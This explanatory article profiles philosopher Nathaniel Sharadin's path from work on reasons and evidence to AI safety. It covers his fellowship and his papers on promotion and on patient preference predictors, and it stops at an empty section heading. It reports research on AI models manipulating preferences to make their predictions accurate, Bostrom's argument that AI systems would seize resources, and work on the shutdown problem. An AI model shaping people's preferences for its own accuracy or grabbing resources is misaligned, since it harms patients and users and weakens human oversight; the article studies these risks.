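# Nathaniel Sharadin: From the Philosophy of Reasons to AI Safety

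## Education, academic posts and the 2023 Center for AI Safety fellowship

Nathaniel (Nate) Sharadin is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, where he holds the rank of assistant professor. His main subjects are ethics, epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. For about ten years he wrote mostly about what makes something a reason to act or a reason to believe. Since 2023 he has also written about the risks of AI, drawing on his earlier work. In a 2024 paper, for instance, he used the philosophical debate over what it is for an action to advance a goal to examine a well-known argument that superintelligent machines would be dangerous. Sharadin trained in a part of philosophy with no obvious connection to computers, but he thinks some influential arguments about AI depend on questions from it.

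Philosophers call a claim normative when it is about what someone ought to do or believe, or has reason to do or believe. "You should leave the house by half past eight" is normative, while "the train leaves at nine" is not. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so a person who wants to catch the train has an instrumental reason to leave early, and a person who has no use for the train does not. An epistemic reason is a reason to believe something, and on the usual view evidence supplies it. Wet pavement is an epistemic reason to believe that it has rained, and it seems to be one whether or not anybody cares about the weather. The two sorts of reason therefore look very different, so it is controversial to hold, as Sharadin does in his 2022 book *Epistemic Instrumentalism Explained*, that they are closely connected.

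AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is engineering, but some of it consists of arguments about what very capable systems would do. Those arguments use words like "goal", "reason" and "value", which philosophers debated long before anyone applied them to machines.

### From Chapel Hill to Hong Kong

Sharadin received his PhD from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014. His dissertation was "Understanding Reasons", according to the UNC Philosophy Department's *Placement* page. He also has an MA, listed in the byline of Sharadin (2019), *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, a commentary for a medical ethics journal. Before finishing the doctorate, he published a 2013 article on reasons for attitudes such as belief and admiration, which is available on PhilArchive.

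Seven people earned doctorates in the department that year, and several of them worked on related problems. Kate Nolfi's dissertation was "Understanding Epistemic Normativity". Finnur Dellsén, who wrote on the epistemology of science and now teaches at the University of Iceland, later wrote two papers with Sharadin. One is about Buridan's ass, the proverbial donkey with no stronger reason to choose either of two equally good bales of hay, and whether belief can face the same predicament as action. The other is about what it takes for an action to promote a desire. Sharadin's later work on AI depends most on this second question.

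After the PhD, Sharadin held a visiting post at Ohio State University, a three-year postdoctoral fellowship at Syracuse University, a tenure-track job at The College of New Jersey and then a tenure-track job in Hong Kong, according to the UNC Philosophy Department. Public records don't include Sharadin's supervisor or the starting dates of these posts, so the dates below are estimates from other evidence.

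The Syracuse post was the Sutton fellowship. According to Syracuse University's *Sutton Fellowships* page, a fellow teaches two courses a year and takes part in the life of the department. The page lists Sharadin among past holders, along with Tamar Gendler, later a dean at Yale, and the epistemologist Brian Weatherson. He was evidently involved with graduate students there. In a Syracuse dissertation from May 2017, *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together*, Dular (2017) thanks him as one of five committee members, with David Sobel, Hille Paakkunainen, Janice Dowell and Sally Haslanger. Dular argued that moral knowledge is harder to get than other knowledge because moral beliefs have higher practical stakes, both for the believer and for other people. This is close to Sharadin's own work on how far practical interests belong in an account of what people should believe.

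By June 2018 he had moved to The College of New Jersey, in Ewing. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin 2018) lists his address as the philosophy department there. A three-year fellowship that began in 2014 or 2015 would fit both this date and the date of his Syracuse dissertation. The paper was something of a departure for him, because it is about statistical models that would predict what treatment an incapacitated patient wants. It started a line of work in medical ethics that eventually led him to machine learning.

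Sharadin had probably arrived at the University of Hong Kong by 15 September 2021, when its repository of publications added a record of his 2019 article, the commentary with the MA in its byline. Universities generally add such records for their own staff, but this is weak evidence, and it is the earliest that places him there. The most recent evidence is much firmer. The university's *Media Contact Directory*, which the philosophy department last updated on 15 December 2025, still lists him as an assistant professor.

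Syracuse University's page lists his specialties as ethics and epistemology, while the University of Hong Kong's lists ethics, the philosophy of AI and epistemology. His publications show the same change, and it is easier to date there. PhilArchive has 33 works under his name, excluding one duplicate entry. Twenty-five of them appeared between 2013 and 2021, and none of those is about machine learning. Their subjects vary, including whether immoral jokes can be funny and the Paris climate agreement, but most return to reasons, belief or both. The closest to AI are three pieces on predicting patients' wishes. His seven works on AI or machine learning all date from 2023 or later.

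### The fellowship

In 2023 Sharadin was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and tries to draw more researchers into the field. Its founder, Dan Hendrycks, has a doctorate in machine learning from the University of California, Berkeley. The center says on its *About Us* page that philosophers are useful because they are good at clarifying concepts, and those of AI safety are still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". It names Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already helped develop the field. Sharadin went on to criticize one of Bostrom's arguments in 2024.

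On 7 September 2022, the center advertised the program on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). Fellows would work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023 and hear guest lectures from philosophers and AI safety researchers. The terms were generous for the humanities, with a $60,000 grant, a housing stipend and, for students, university fees.

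Edson and colleagues addressed the offer to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but Sharadin had finished his PhD in 2014 and was already an assistant professor, as the Center for AI Safety notes in its profile of him. The center's later, looser description of the program invites philosophers "from a variety of backgrounds", so the center may have broadened eligibility once applications came in. Sharadin may not have been the only exception. The Hong Kong biography of Simon Goldstein, another participant, lists the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy and Lingnan University as previous employers, in addition to the center.

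Open Philanthropy, a large American funder whose concerns include advanced AI, recommended the $1,433,000 grant to the center that funded the fellowship. The fellowship cost less than that, because the grant also supported prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and a workshop on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model performs on inputs deliberately designed to fool it.

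The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page describes the fellows' work in three steps. A fellow identifies an unclear concept in the existing AI safety literature, works through the problem using conceptual analysis and earlier philosophical writing on it, and publishes the result so that researchers and decision-makers can use it to rethink their strategies. The center's sample questions were broad: how to build systems that are more likely to behave ethically as the world changes, what processes might shape the behavior of advanced systems, and whether and how such systems could pose an existential risk.

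This approach assumes that muddled concepts are among the things holding the field back, and someone who thinks the hard part is engineering would have spent the grant differently. The approach suits a philosopher with Sharadin's background, and his 2024 paper follows it closely. He takes the word "promote", which arguments about AI risk use without defining, and goes through the definitions that philosophers have proposed.

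Of the thirteen lecturers on the center's list, nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Railton, Shelly Kagan of Yale and Hilary Greaves of Oxford. The other four were machine-learning researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge. Sharadin had already disagreed in print with one of the philosophers, L.A. Paul of Yale. Paul has argued that in certain cases people cannot decide rationally by imagining what an experience will be like for them. Sharadin replied in a 2015 paper that the argument fails even if one grants Paul a range of assumptions.

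The Center for AI Safety's news list for the program shows what other participants worked on. Elliott Thornley wrote on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a capable system that will let people switch it off. J. Dmitri Gallow circulated a draft in June 2023 on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources. Sharadin addressed the same claim in his 2024 paper. William D'Alessandro asked whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe, and Jacqueline Harding worked on what it means for a language model to represent something. Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, the most prolific pair, argued in one paper that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) reduce the risk of catastrophe. The list also includes Mitchell Barrington, Nicholas Laskowski and Robert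 Long.

Sharadin's own entries differ from most of these. Between June and August 2023 he gave two radio interviews, to the BBC and Bloomberg, and wrote two op-eds on AI policy. His one research article on the list, "Predicting and Preferring", returns to incapacitated patients and examines what changes when machine learning is used to predict their preferences. The list therefore shows him mostly as a public commentator, while his colleagues were releasing drafts on shutdown and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction). He may also have been doing theoretical work in those months, since philosophy papers take a long time to appear and his more technical ones came later.

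He wrote some of that later work with the same people. He and Harding wrote "What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?" for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Governments and companies now pay for evaluations of what AI models can do, and Harding and Sharadin point out that nobody had examined what it means to say a model can do something. He also wrote a 2023 commentary with D'Alessandro and Harry Lloyd on the danger that language models could help people make biological weapons. Both are on PhilArchive, and they are the only two of his seven AI works with co-authors.

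The Center for AI Safety counted eighteen original papers from the fellows as a group, on topics that included interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and multipolar scenarios, in which several powerful AI systems exist at once. The center described the papers as soon to be published, so the count is little evidence of how other philosophers received them. The center also wanted more academic philosophers to work on AI safety, so Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on the subject, with submissions due on 1 November 2023. Sharadin had been publishing on desires and promotion in this mainstream journal since 2015, and his paper on instrumental convergence also appeared there. Fellows received $50,000 to run a workshop bringing together technical and conceptual researchers.

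### The workshop and the Hong Kong group

Sharadin's own contribution to that effort was the 1st AI Impacts Workshop, which the Center for AI Safety credits him with creating. The center announced it in July 2023, and the AI&Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong was to host it on 14 and 15 March 2024. (Whether the $50,000 went to this workshop or to another one is unclear.)

Its topic was benchmarking, the practice of giving AI models a standard set of tasks and comparing their scores. Benchmarking raises the question that he and Harding were asking, which is whether a model has an ability if it passes a test with one wording of the instructions and fails it with another. A benchmark score does not settle this, but a regulator who wants to restrict models with dangerous abilities needs some answer.

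The lab's director is Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language who holds a chair at the university and co-wrote *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Goldstein and Frank Hong joined Sharadin in Hong Kong. According to the University of Hong Kong's *People* page, Goldstein became an associate professor there after his time at the Center for AI Safety, and Hong, a recent PhD from the University of Southern California, combined a research fellowship at the center with a postdoctoral position in the lab. Sharadin thus had colleagues working on the same problems, which few philosophers of his background would have had in 2023.

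Others in the department have also moved toward AI. Boris Babic works on the law and ethics of AI, especially in medicine, and Rachel Sterken studies how information technology changes communication. Five of the eleven philosophers in the December 2025 directory list some aspect of AI as an area of expertise. The University of Hong Kong's page groups Sharadin's current AI research under two headings. "Capabilities identification" is the project with Harding. "Evaluative alignment" concerns how to make AI systems respond to human values. In "Morality First?", a paper on that subject, he argues against teaching them moral values before any others.

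## Early work on reasons, goals and evidence

The questions Sharadin now asks about AI go back to two projects he worked on from about 2015 to 2022. One was about promotion, the relation between an action and a goal it advances. In the other, he asked why people should believe what the evidence supports, and answered that doing so helps them get what they want. That answer uses the idea of promotion, so both projects gave him reason to want a good account of it.

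### Promotion and the baseline problem

Almost all philosophers agree that instrumental reasons depend on what promotes the agent's goals. Sharadin calls this view promotionalism in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). Some followers of David Hume hold that all reasons for action work this way. For them, a theory of promotion is a large part of a theory of what anyone has reason to do.

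An action can promote a goal without achieving it. Buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of winning $100 even if the ticket loses. It is therefore natural to define promotion in terms of probability:

An action promotes goal G if and only if pr(G | the agent does it) > B.

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent achieves G, given the action, and B is a baseline that this probability must exceed. Fischer, in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, calls the question of what that baseline is the Baseline Question, and it is surprisingly hard to answer.

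Mark Schroeder, who defends a Humean theory of reasons, suggested comparing the action with doing nothing. But suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it if he does nothing further, while any follow-up, even a polite email, will ruin his chances. Doing nothing surely promotes his getting the job. But it can't on Schroeder's baseline, because the probability of Artie getting the job if he does nothing would have to be greater than itself.

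Stephen Finlay compares the chance of success if an agent does an action with the chance if she doesn't. Jeffrey Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo, the main critics of purely probabilistic accounts, answered with a case about buttons. Debbie will get what she wants if she presses A or B, but not if she presses C. She presses A, and if she hadn't, she would certainly have pressed B. Her chance of success given that she doesn't press A is therefore 1, and pressing A cannot raise it. Finlay's account implies that pressing A does nothing to promote Debbie's desire, even though it immediately satisfies that desire.

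Eden Lin doesn't accept that Debbie promotes her desire, since it was certain to come true anyway. Lin's baseline is the goal's probability just before the action, so an action promotes a goal when it makes the goal more likely than it was then. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019), set aside the dispute about Debbie and argue against this baseline with a different case, about a runner training for a marathon. Sharadin's 2024 paper has a version about tenure, in which Artie, who got the job, is choosing a publication plan.

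| Plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if Artie does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | .88 | .95 |
| Publish sporadically | .10 | .75 |
| Publish nothing | .02 | .001 |

Artie's chance of tenure just before choosing is the average of the figures in the last column, weighted by how likely each plan is:

(.88 × .95) + (.10 × .75) + (.02 × .001) = .836 + .075 + .00002 ≈ .911

If Artie now starts publishing sporadically, his chance of tenure drops from .911 to .75. By Lin's definition, sporadic publication doesn't promote tenure and even works against it. This is absurd, because a three-in-four chance of tenure counts in favor of a plan even if another plan is better.

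The trouble comes from Artie's good character. Suppose Artie were lazy, with a .10 chance of publishing regularly, .10 of publishing sporadically and .80 of publishing nothing. His prior chance of tenure would be about .17, and planning to publish sporadically, with the same .75 chance of success, would then count as promoting tenure. How much a plan helps shouldn't depend on how likely the person was to do something better. Lin saw that the view has results like this and accepted them, calling this "biting a bullet".

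Sharadin and Dellsén's solution is to stop looking for a single baseline. On their contrastive account, an action promotes a goal only as compared with some particular alternative:

Doing X rather than Y promotes G if and only if pr(G | X) > pr(G | Y).

Publishing sporadically promotes tenure when the alternative is not publishing at all, because the probability of tenure is .75 rather than .001, but not when the alternative is publishing regularly, which would make it .95. Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A rather than C, but not by pressing A rather than B, because B would have done just as well. Artie promotes getting the Princeton job by doing nothing rather than sending an email.

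People do say that buying a ticket promotes winning, without mentioning an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as implicit comparisons with an alternative that is clear from context, usually not doing the action. They think this also explains why Finlay's and Schroeder's baselines looked plausible, since people often have those comparisons in mind.

If instrumental reasons depend on promotion and promotion is always comparative, then those reasons are comparative too. Artie has a reason to publish sporadically rather than not at all, but no non-comparative reason to publish sporadically. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, had already argued for comparative reasons with a simpler example. A friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but it isn't a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one. Anyone who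 rejects this view of reasons has at least one alternative, Luke Elson's minimal probabilism, which is non-contrastive. Sharadin grants that it also solves the baseline problems, so the cases about Artie and Debbie don't by themselves establish the contrastive account. He leaves a fuller comparison of the two views for another time.

### Goals that nobody can achieve

Another problem affects every account that uses only probability, including contrastive ones. Sharadin imagines an Extreme Ascetic, who wants none of their own desires to come true. This desire can't come true, because if it did, one of the ascetic's desires would have come true, so its probability is 0 whatever the ascetic does. The ascetic can take either a placebo or a pill that will frustrate a large share of their desires. Sharadin thinks the ascetic has a reason to take the pill, and that the pill promotes the desire without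 making it any more likely to come true.

In "Problems for Pure Probabilism about Promotion" (2015), Sharadin explained this with the idea of fit, the degree to which the world matches the content of a desire. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where they have counted 99% of the grains fits that desire better than one where they have counted half. The pill improves the fit between the world and what the ascetic wants. But fit alone gives the wrong answer about lotteries, because the most likely result of buying a $1 ticket is being a dollar poorer. Sharadin therefore proposed that an action promotes a desire if it improves the fit or raises the probability that the desire will be satisfied.

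DiPaolo and Behrends, in *Reason to Promotion Inferences* (2015), objected to inferring that an action promotes a particular desire from the fact that someone has a reason to do it. Perhaps the ascetic has a reason to take the pill, but it comes from a neighboring desire, such as wanting as few desires as possible to come true. That desire can be satisfied, so an ordinary probabilistic account of promotion applies to it. Sharadin replied in *Checking the Neighborhood* (2016) that something must explain why the ascetic has reason to want this, and the best explanation is that wanting it promotes the original, impossible desire. This reply isn't very convincing, since people want plenty of things without having a reason to want them. Sharadin and Dellsén later noted that it relies on contentious assumptions.

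Lin pressed the objection with a case in which the ascetic has only the impossible desire, without the neighboring one, and taking the pill would be slightly unpleasant. Lin thinks that any reason against taking the pill, however weak, would then outweigh the reason for it, and concludes that there was never a reason for it. Sharadin and Dellsén don't share this intuition, and they add that a reason can exist even if other reasons always outweigh it. They also offer a case with two pills, one of which frustrates every desire that the other does plus one more. Lin has to say that the ascetic has no more reason to take the stronger pill than the weaker one, which they find bewildering. This is their best reply, but Lin could say that anyone who prefers the stronger pill is tacitly assuming that the ascetic still has the neighboring desire. Sharadin and Dellsén admit that intuitions will vary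 here.

Elson also criticized the fit-based account, but Sharadin himself, writing with Dellsén, raised the most damaging objections. Because the account counts a gain in either fit or probability as enough to promote a desire, it gives bad results when an action increases one and decreases the other. Suppose Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49, and someone offers to swap them for one ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery with a prize of 100 bars. The swap raises her chance of having 100 bars from zero to 1%, so on the 2015 account it promotes her desire, even though it will almost certainly leave her with no chocolate. The account also has no natural way to measure how much an action promotes a desire, because it gives no rule for weighing a gain in fit against a gain in probability.

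Their replacement combines the two. Each possible outcome of an action gets a number for fit, from 0 if it completely frustrates the desire to 1 if it completely satisfies it. The action's expected fit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action. Doing X rather than Y promotes a desire if X has the higher expected fit, and the size of the difference gives the degree of promotion. If fit is the share of the 100 bars that Annie ends up with, keeping her chocolate scores .49 and swapping it scores (.01 × 1) + (.99 × 0) = .01, so she should keep it. The account also gives the right result for the ascetic's pill, because a world with fewer satisfied desires fits the ascetic's desire better even though a perfect fit is impossible.

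The probabilities can be objective chances or the agent's own estimates, and Sharadin and Dellsén accept both readings. If an umbrella has holes that nobody has noticed, opening it promotes staying dry only on the second reading. Assigning numbers to fit is harder. Chocolate bars are easy to count, but the account gives no method for scoring how well the world matches a wish to be a good parent. Sharadin and Dellsén also leave open whether two people who want the same thing must score the same outcome alike. Dellsén later used the same structure in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, where promoting progress is, roughly, raising expected progress.

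### Why believe what the evidence supports?

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that epistemic reasons are a kind of instrumental reason. On this view, dark clouds are a reason to believe it will rain because people whose beliefs follow the evidence are better at getting what they want. Sharadin calls the rival view intrinsicalism. Intrinsicalists hold that evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever they want, and that this is a basic fact that goals don't explain.

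The obvious objection is that goals vary. Someone whose medical tests point to a terminal illness might only be devastated to believe it, and might have no goal that the truth would serve. Instrumentalists seem to have to say that this person has no reason to believe the test results, but most people would say that the results are still a reason. In *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence* (2016; in print in *Synthese*, 2018), Sharadin calls this the Universality Challenge and sets it out as three claims that can't all be true: everyone has a reason to follow the evidence, this reason is instrumental, and no instrumental reason is a reason for everyone.

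Instrumentalists had usually tried to deny the last claim. Some said that everyone has a general interest in believing the truth. But Thomas Kelly, an intrinsicalist, reports that he doesn't care at all whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and this is easy to believe. It would be circular to insist that Kelly must care because otherwise the reason wouldn't be universal.

Others said that true beliefs help with any goal. Hilary Kornblith gives the example of buying a toaster, which requires accurate beliefs about what each toaster would do and what the buyer values. Most truths have nothing to do with toasters, so the argument needs a further premise. Schroeder suggested, without quite endorsing it, that beliefs are connected closely enough for any error to spread to other beliefs that matter. Sharadin thinks this claim is far too strong. Suppose he wakes up believing, on no evidence,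 that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday, and he wants coffee. A few minutes later a colleague proves him wrong, and he drops the belief. It is very hard to see how the false belief hindered any of his goals in the meantime.

He made earlier versions of both criticisms in a 2015 paper, "Reasons and Promotion". In the *Synthese* paper he notes that philosophers dispute what promoting an interest means, and assumes a roughly probabilistic account so he can proceed with the argument.

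After rejecting his own side's defenses, Sharadin gives up the claim that everyone has a reason to follow the evidence. He says the reason is widespread but not universal. People want the truth about many things, and many other truths turn out to be indirectly useful. People therefore rarely encounter the exceptions, which he compares to black swans, and naturally come to think that the reason always exists.

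Sharadin offers two explanations for why someone might still insist that the patient has a reason to believe the test results, even after hearing that this could be an exception. Drawing on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, he suggests that people call beliefs rational or irrational partly to coordinate, so that they can rely on each other's judgment, and that admitting exceptions would weaken the practice. He also thinks that apparent exceptions are usually not real. The patient probably has some goal that the truth would serve, such as making a will, and an observer could easily miss it.

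This is a good explanation of why people would believe in a universal reason even if there weren't one. But it gives no reason to think that there isn't one, and Sharadin says the paper contains no positive argument for instrumentalism over its rival. *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby 2022), another defense of the view, discusses the same objection under its older name, "too few reasons". Willoughby grants that philosophers judge such cases as Kelly does, but says it would be worth testing experimentally how uniform the judgment is. If non-philosophers disagreed about the patient, Sharadin would have much less to explain away. Some other instrumentalists try to keep the reason universal, or close to it, by appealing to the goals of groups rather than individuals.

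### From the ecumenical view to the 2022 book

Sharadin's next *Synthese* paper, "Ecumenical Epistemic Instrumentalism" (2019), proposes a weaker form of instrumentalism. Sharadin argues that instrumentalists should claim only that whenever someone has an epistemic reason, they also have an instrumental one, not that epistemic reasons are instrumental reasons. This leaves room for an epistemic reason to be something quite different from a means to an end. But the weaker claim still faces the Universality Challenge, because it implies that if the patient has no instrumental reason to believe the test results, the patient has no epistemic reason to believe them either.

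In *Epistemic Instrumentalism Explained* (2022), Sharadin separates the question of what makes a belief epistemically correct from the question of why being correct matters. The earlier debate had tended to treat these as one. Similarly, traffic law settles which side of the road is correct, whatever a driver's plans for the day, but the reason to care about driving on that side is that people want to arrive alive.

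First-order instrumentalism, one answer to the question about correctness, is the view that what people should believe varies with what promotes their well-being. Sharadin rejects it because he thinks it explains too little. Critics usually object that it gives the wrong verdicts about particular cases, such as the patient's, but he thinks those objections fail. He defends second-order instrumentalism, which is about why correctness matters. In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard similarly distinguishes instrumentalism about the norms of belief from instrumentalism about the source of their authority.

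This position is better than the one in the 2016 paper because a second-order instrumentalist can say that the patient who ignores the test results believes incorrectly, whatever the patient wants. A second-order instrumentalist can therefore agree with Kelly about much of what makes the case compelling. The remaining disagreement is about whether this mistake must matter to the patient, as many intrinsicalists would say it must.

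Second-order instrumentalism is also compatible with many theories of which beliefs are correct. Sharadin considers this neutrality an advantage, but he argues that instrumentalists can give it up. He draws on cognitive science and psychology to develop a more specific theory that he calls epistemic ecologism.

The journal *Inquiry* planned a symposium on the book. Hille Paakkunainen of Syracuse wrote a contribution called "Epistemic Authority without Instrumentalism", which Paakkunainen listed as forthcoming in 2025. The title challenges the book's central argument for second-order instrumentalism, which is that it explains epistemic authority. Sharadin does not appear to have published a reply.

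### Reasons that hold whatever the goal

Sharadin's difficulty over evidence is one form of a more general question. If reasons depend on goals, and people can want almost anything, does everyone still share some reasons? In his 2024 paper, Sharadin collects several famous arguments that everyone does. On a common reading, Kant argued that creatures with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls thought that people with very different ideas of a good life would all want certain "primary goods", and Robert Nozick later compared true belief to these goods. Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who has goals has reason to value their own capacity to have them.

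These arguments all reach welcome conclusions, but Nick Bostrom used the same pattern to argue that superintelligent machines with almost any goals would have reason to seize resources. Sharadin's work on evidence makes this harder for him to dismiss quickly, because he had argued that a reason can be nearly universal and still have exceptions. Bostrom claims only that the reason to acquire resources is nearly universal, so, as Sharadin acknowledges, finding one strange goal that extra resources wouldn't help is not enough to refute Bostrom. Sharadin has to show that such goals are common, and whether they are depends on what it takes to promote a goal.

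## From predicting patients' wishes to arguing for AI regulation

Sharadin's first work on predictive models was about hospital patients who can't say what treatment they want. Doctors normally follow a patient's informed decisions. If the patient is unconscious or confused, they look for an advance directive, a statement of wishes made beforehand, or ask a surrogate, such as a spouse or adult child. But most patients have no directive, and surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would choose. A patient preference predictor is a statistical or machine-learning model that would help by estimating the patient's preference from facts such as age, education and religion, using data on what similar people want. Annette Rid and David Wendler, two proponents, have suggested collecting the data through a national survey of competent adults.

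### Statistics about patients

The 2018 paper that began this line of work compares the use of predictors to a puzzle in law, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. Suppose 90% of the spectators at a rodeo climbed the fence without paying. A randomly chosen spectator very probably didn't pay, yet most people think a court shouldn't find him liable on that evidence alone. Legal scholars call this naked statistical evidence, because it is about the group and nothing ties it to the individual. A predictor that infers a patient's wishes from those of similar people seems to rely on the same sort of evidence. Sharadin sketched a "vindicating" and a "debunking" reply, and suggested answering the hospital problem the same way as the court problem.

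His 2019 commentary in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* is about Mr T, an 88-year-old black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. Mr T can't speak or swallow, and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether Mr T would therefore want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe to help him breathe. Sharadin assumes that it is sometimes acceptable for doctors to use predictors because, like directives and surrogates, they are a way of finding out what the patient would have decided. He asks how anyone could build one properly.

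The builder has to decide what information to use. Sharadin would leave out preferences that rest on a plainly false moral belief. If victims of domestic abuse were less likely to want palliative care because they thought they deserved to suffer, doctors shouldn't act on that. He would also leave out trivial preferences, such as preferring basketball to football. These might predict treatment choices quite well, but people want life-and-death decisions to reflect what is central to them, such as their religion.

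The builder must also decide how much each remaining fact should count. Sharadin doubts that any data could show that ethnicity should count a third as much as religion for every Asian Catholic patient. Choosing the weights that predict best, as a statistician would recommend, is right only if accuracy is all that matters, and the basketball example suggests that it isn't.

Well-informed people can disagree about these decisions without anyone making a mistake, so a hospital could face several reasonable predictors that give different answers. Sharadin suggests giving them equal weight by treating each answer as an independent piece of evidence. This would go wrong if the predictors had the same source. Suppose a doctor starts at 50–50 on whether a patient wants a feeding tube, and two predictors each put the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they are independent, the odds multiply to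 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both were built from the same national survey, they wouldn't be independent, and a doctor who was 94% sure would be much too confident. Sharadin only sketches the proposal, and he never says whether Mr T should get the tube.

### Predictions that change preferences

None of these problems depends on machine learning, although people were already proposing to use it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making* (2018), Lamanna and Byrne suggested using health records and social media to estimate how likely a patient would be to consent to a treatment. In *Predicting and preferring*, published in *Inquiry* on 25 September 2023, the year of his fellowship, Sharadin argued that machine-learning predictors have a moral problem of their own.

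The argument starts from how researchers score predictive models. A weather model is accurate if it rains on 80% of the days for which the model gives an 80% chance of rain. An inaccurate prediction can be corrected by changing either the prediction or the world. Someone whose climate model predicts three degrees of warming could help the prediction come true by emitting as much carbon as possible. Deep learning, the usual way of training modern AI, rewards accuracy and typically doesn't restrict how a model achieves it. Sharadin says that a model is "incentivized" to do something if doing it improves the model's performance, so a model can have incentives without wanting anything.

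People can make a prediction come true by acting on it, though a weather model can't make it rain. If a hedge fund's model predicts that a share will fall, and the fund publicly bets against the share, other investors may lose confidence and sell, pushing the price down. Machine-learning researchers don't agree on a name for this, and Sharadin reluctantly calls it performative prediction.

The same thing happens with preferences. A video service predicts that someone will like a certain kind of video and shows them more of it. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the person comes to like those videos a little more, and the prediction becomes more accurate. Sharadin thinks a patient preference predictor is in effect a recommendation system for medical care. Telling patients that they prefer radiation to surgery could make some of them prefer it.

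Doctors may sometimes try to change a patient's mind, for example by urging a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion, but not for the sake of improving a model's accuracy. Sharadin imagines a doctor whose model, Happy Patient, has wrongly predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. To change the patient's mind, the doctor offers gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps and complains about the damage to Happy Patient's accuracy, and the patient asks for a referral.

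Sharadin accepts that any prediction doctors use will have some effect on patients, but he demands that influencing patients not be a means to making the predictions accurate. A hospital can remove this incentive for its doctors by not rewarding them for the model's score. He says nobody has a method of showing that the incentive is absent in a model trained with deep learning. He therefore puts the burden of proof on the researchers, and thinks the review boards that approve medical research should block experiments involving patients until researchers can meet it.

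Defenders of predictors can reasonably reply that the incentive depends on how the model is trained. A predictor trained once on a completed survey can't improve its score by changing anyone's mind, because the answers are already fixed. By Sharadin's own definition, its training gives it no incentive to shape preferences. Video services, by contrast, keep retraining their models on what people watch after seeing the recommendations. A hospital could use a fixed model, show its output only to doctors and check its accuracy on people who had never seen its predictions. The patient in the Happy Patient story is awake and arguing, but many of the patients in question are unconscious, so a prediction can't influence them directly.

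This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because hospitals would want to update the model, perhaps using the opinions of recovered patients, and the treatment it recommended might have changed those opinions. Still, it suggests that a review board could safely approve some experiments without waiting for a general method of inspecting a model's incentives. Not using a predictor also has risks, because doctors will then often rely on a surrogate who guesses wrong.

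Sharadin concludes by connecting this to the alignment problem, roughly the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. Researchers often can't control a model's incentives, or can't find out what they are. He calls the alignment problem "big, fuzzy, and poorly understood", and isn't sure what progress on it would look like. The problem about patients is small and precise by comparison, so he thinks it would be a mistake to wait for a general solution before objecting to a particular use of AI.

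### A model for each patient

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor, a language model trained further on one patient's emails, social media posts and browsing history so that its predictions would come from that person's own record. The proposal responds directly to the worry about group statistics, which Sharadin by then considered the most important objection to predictors. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024), Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that it works.

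He objects that Earp and colleagues give little reason to expect language models to be good at this. They argue that because such models are built for prediction, they should be able to predict medical preferences if given enough good data. Sharadin answers that being built for prediction is not enough, since climate models are too. He adds that a language model's answers can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, and that nobody knows how to test a given wording across all the situations where a hospital would use it. He also repeats the argument about shaping preferences and extends it by arguing that some preferences are easier to predict than others, so a system rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make people's preferences more predictable.

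The comparison with climate models was never very good, because language models learn from text in which people constantly say what they want and why. It looks worse in 2026, now that language models can do many things nobody specifically trained them to do. But general ability doesn't show that a model can predict whether a particular person would want resuscitation. That would need testing against the choices of people who can still speak for themselves. When Sharadin wrote, the personalized predictor was only a proposal, with few technical details. PhilArchive lists no later paper of his on the subject.

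Sharadin prefers the less technical solution of requiring an advance directive from anyone who wants publicly subsidized non-emergency care. This would produce more directives, though some people would presumably fill out the form without much thought.

### Should researchers publish?

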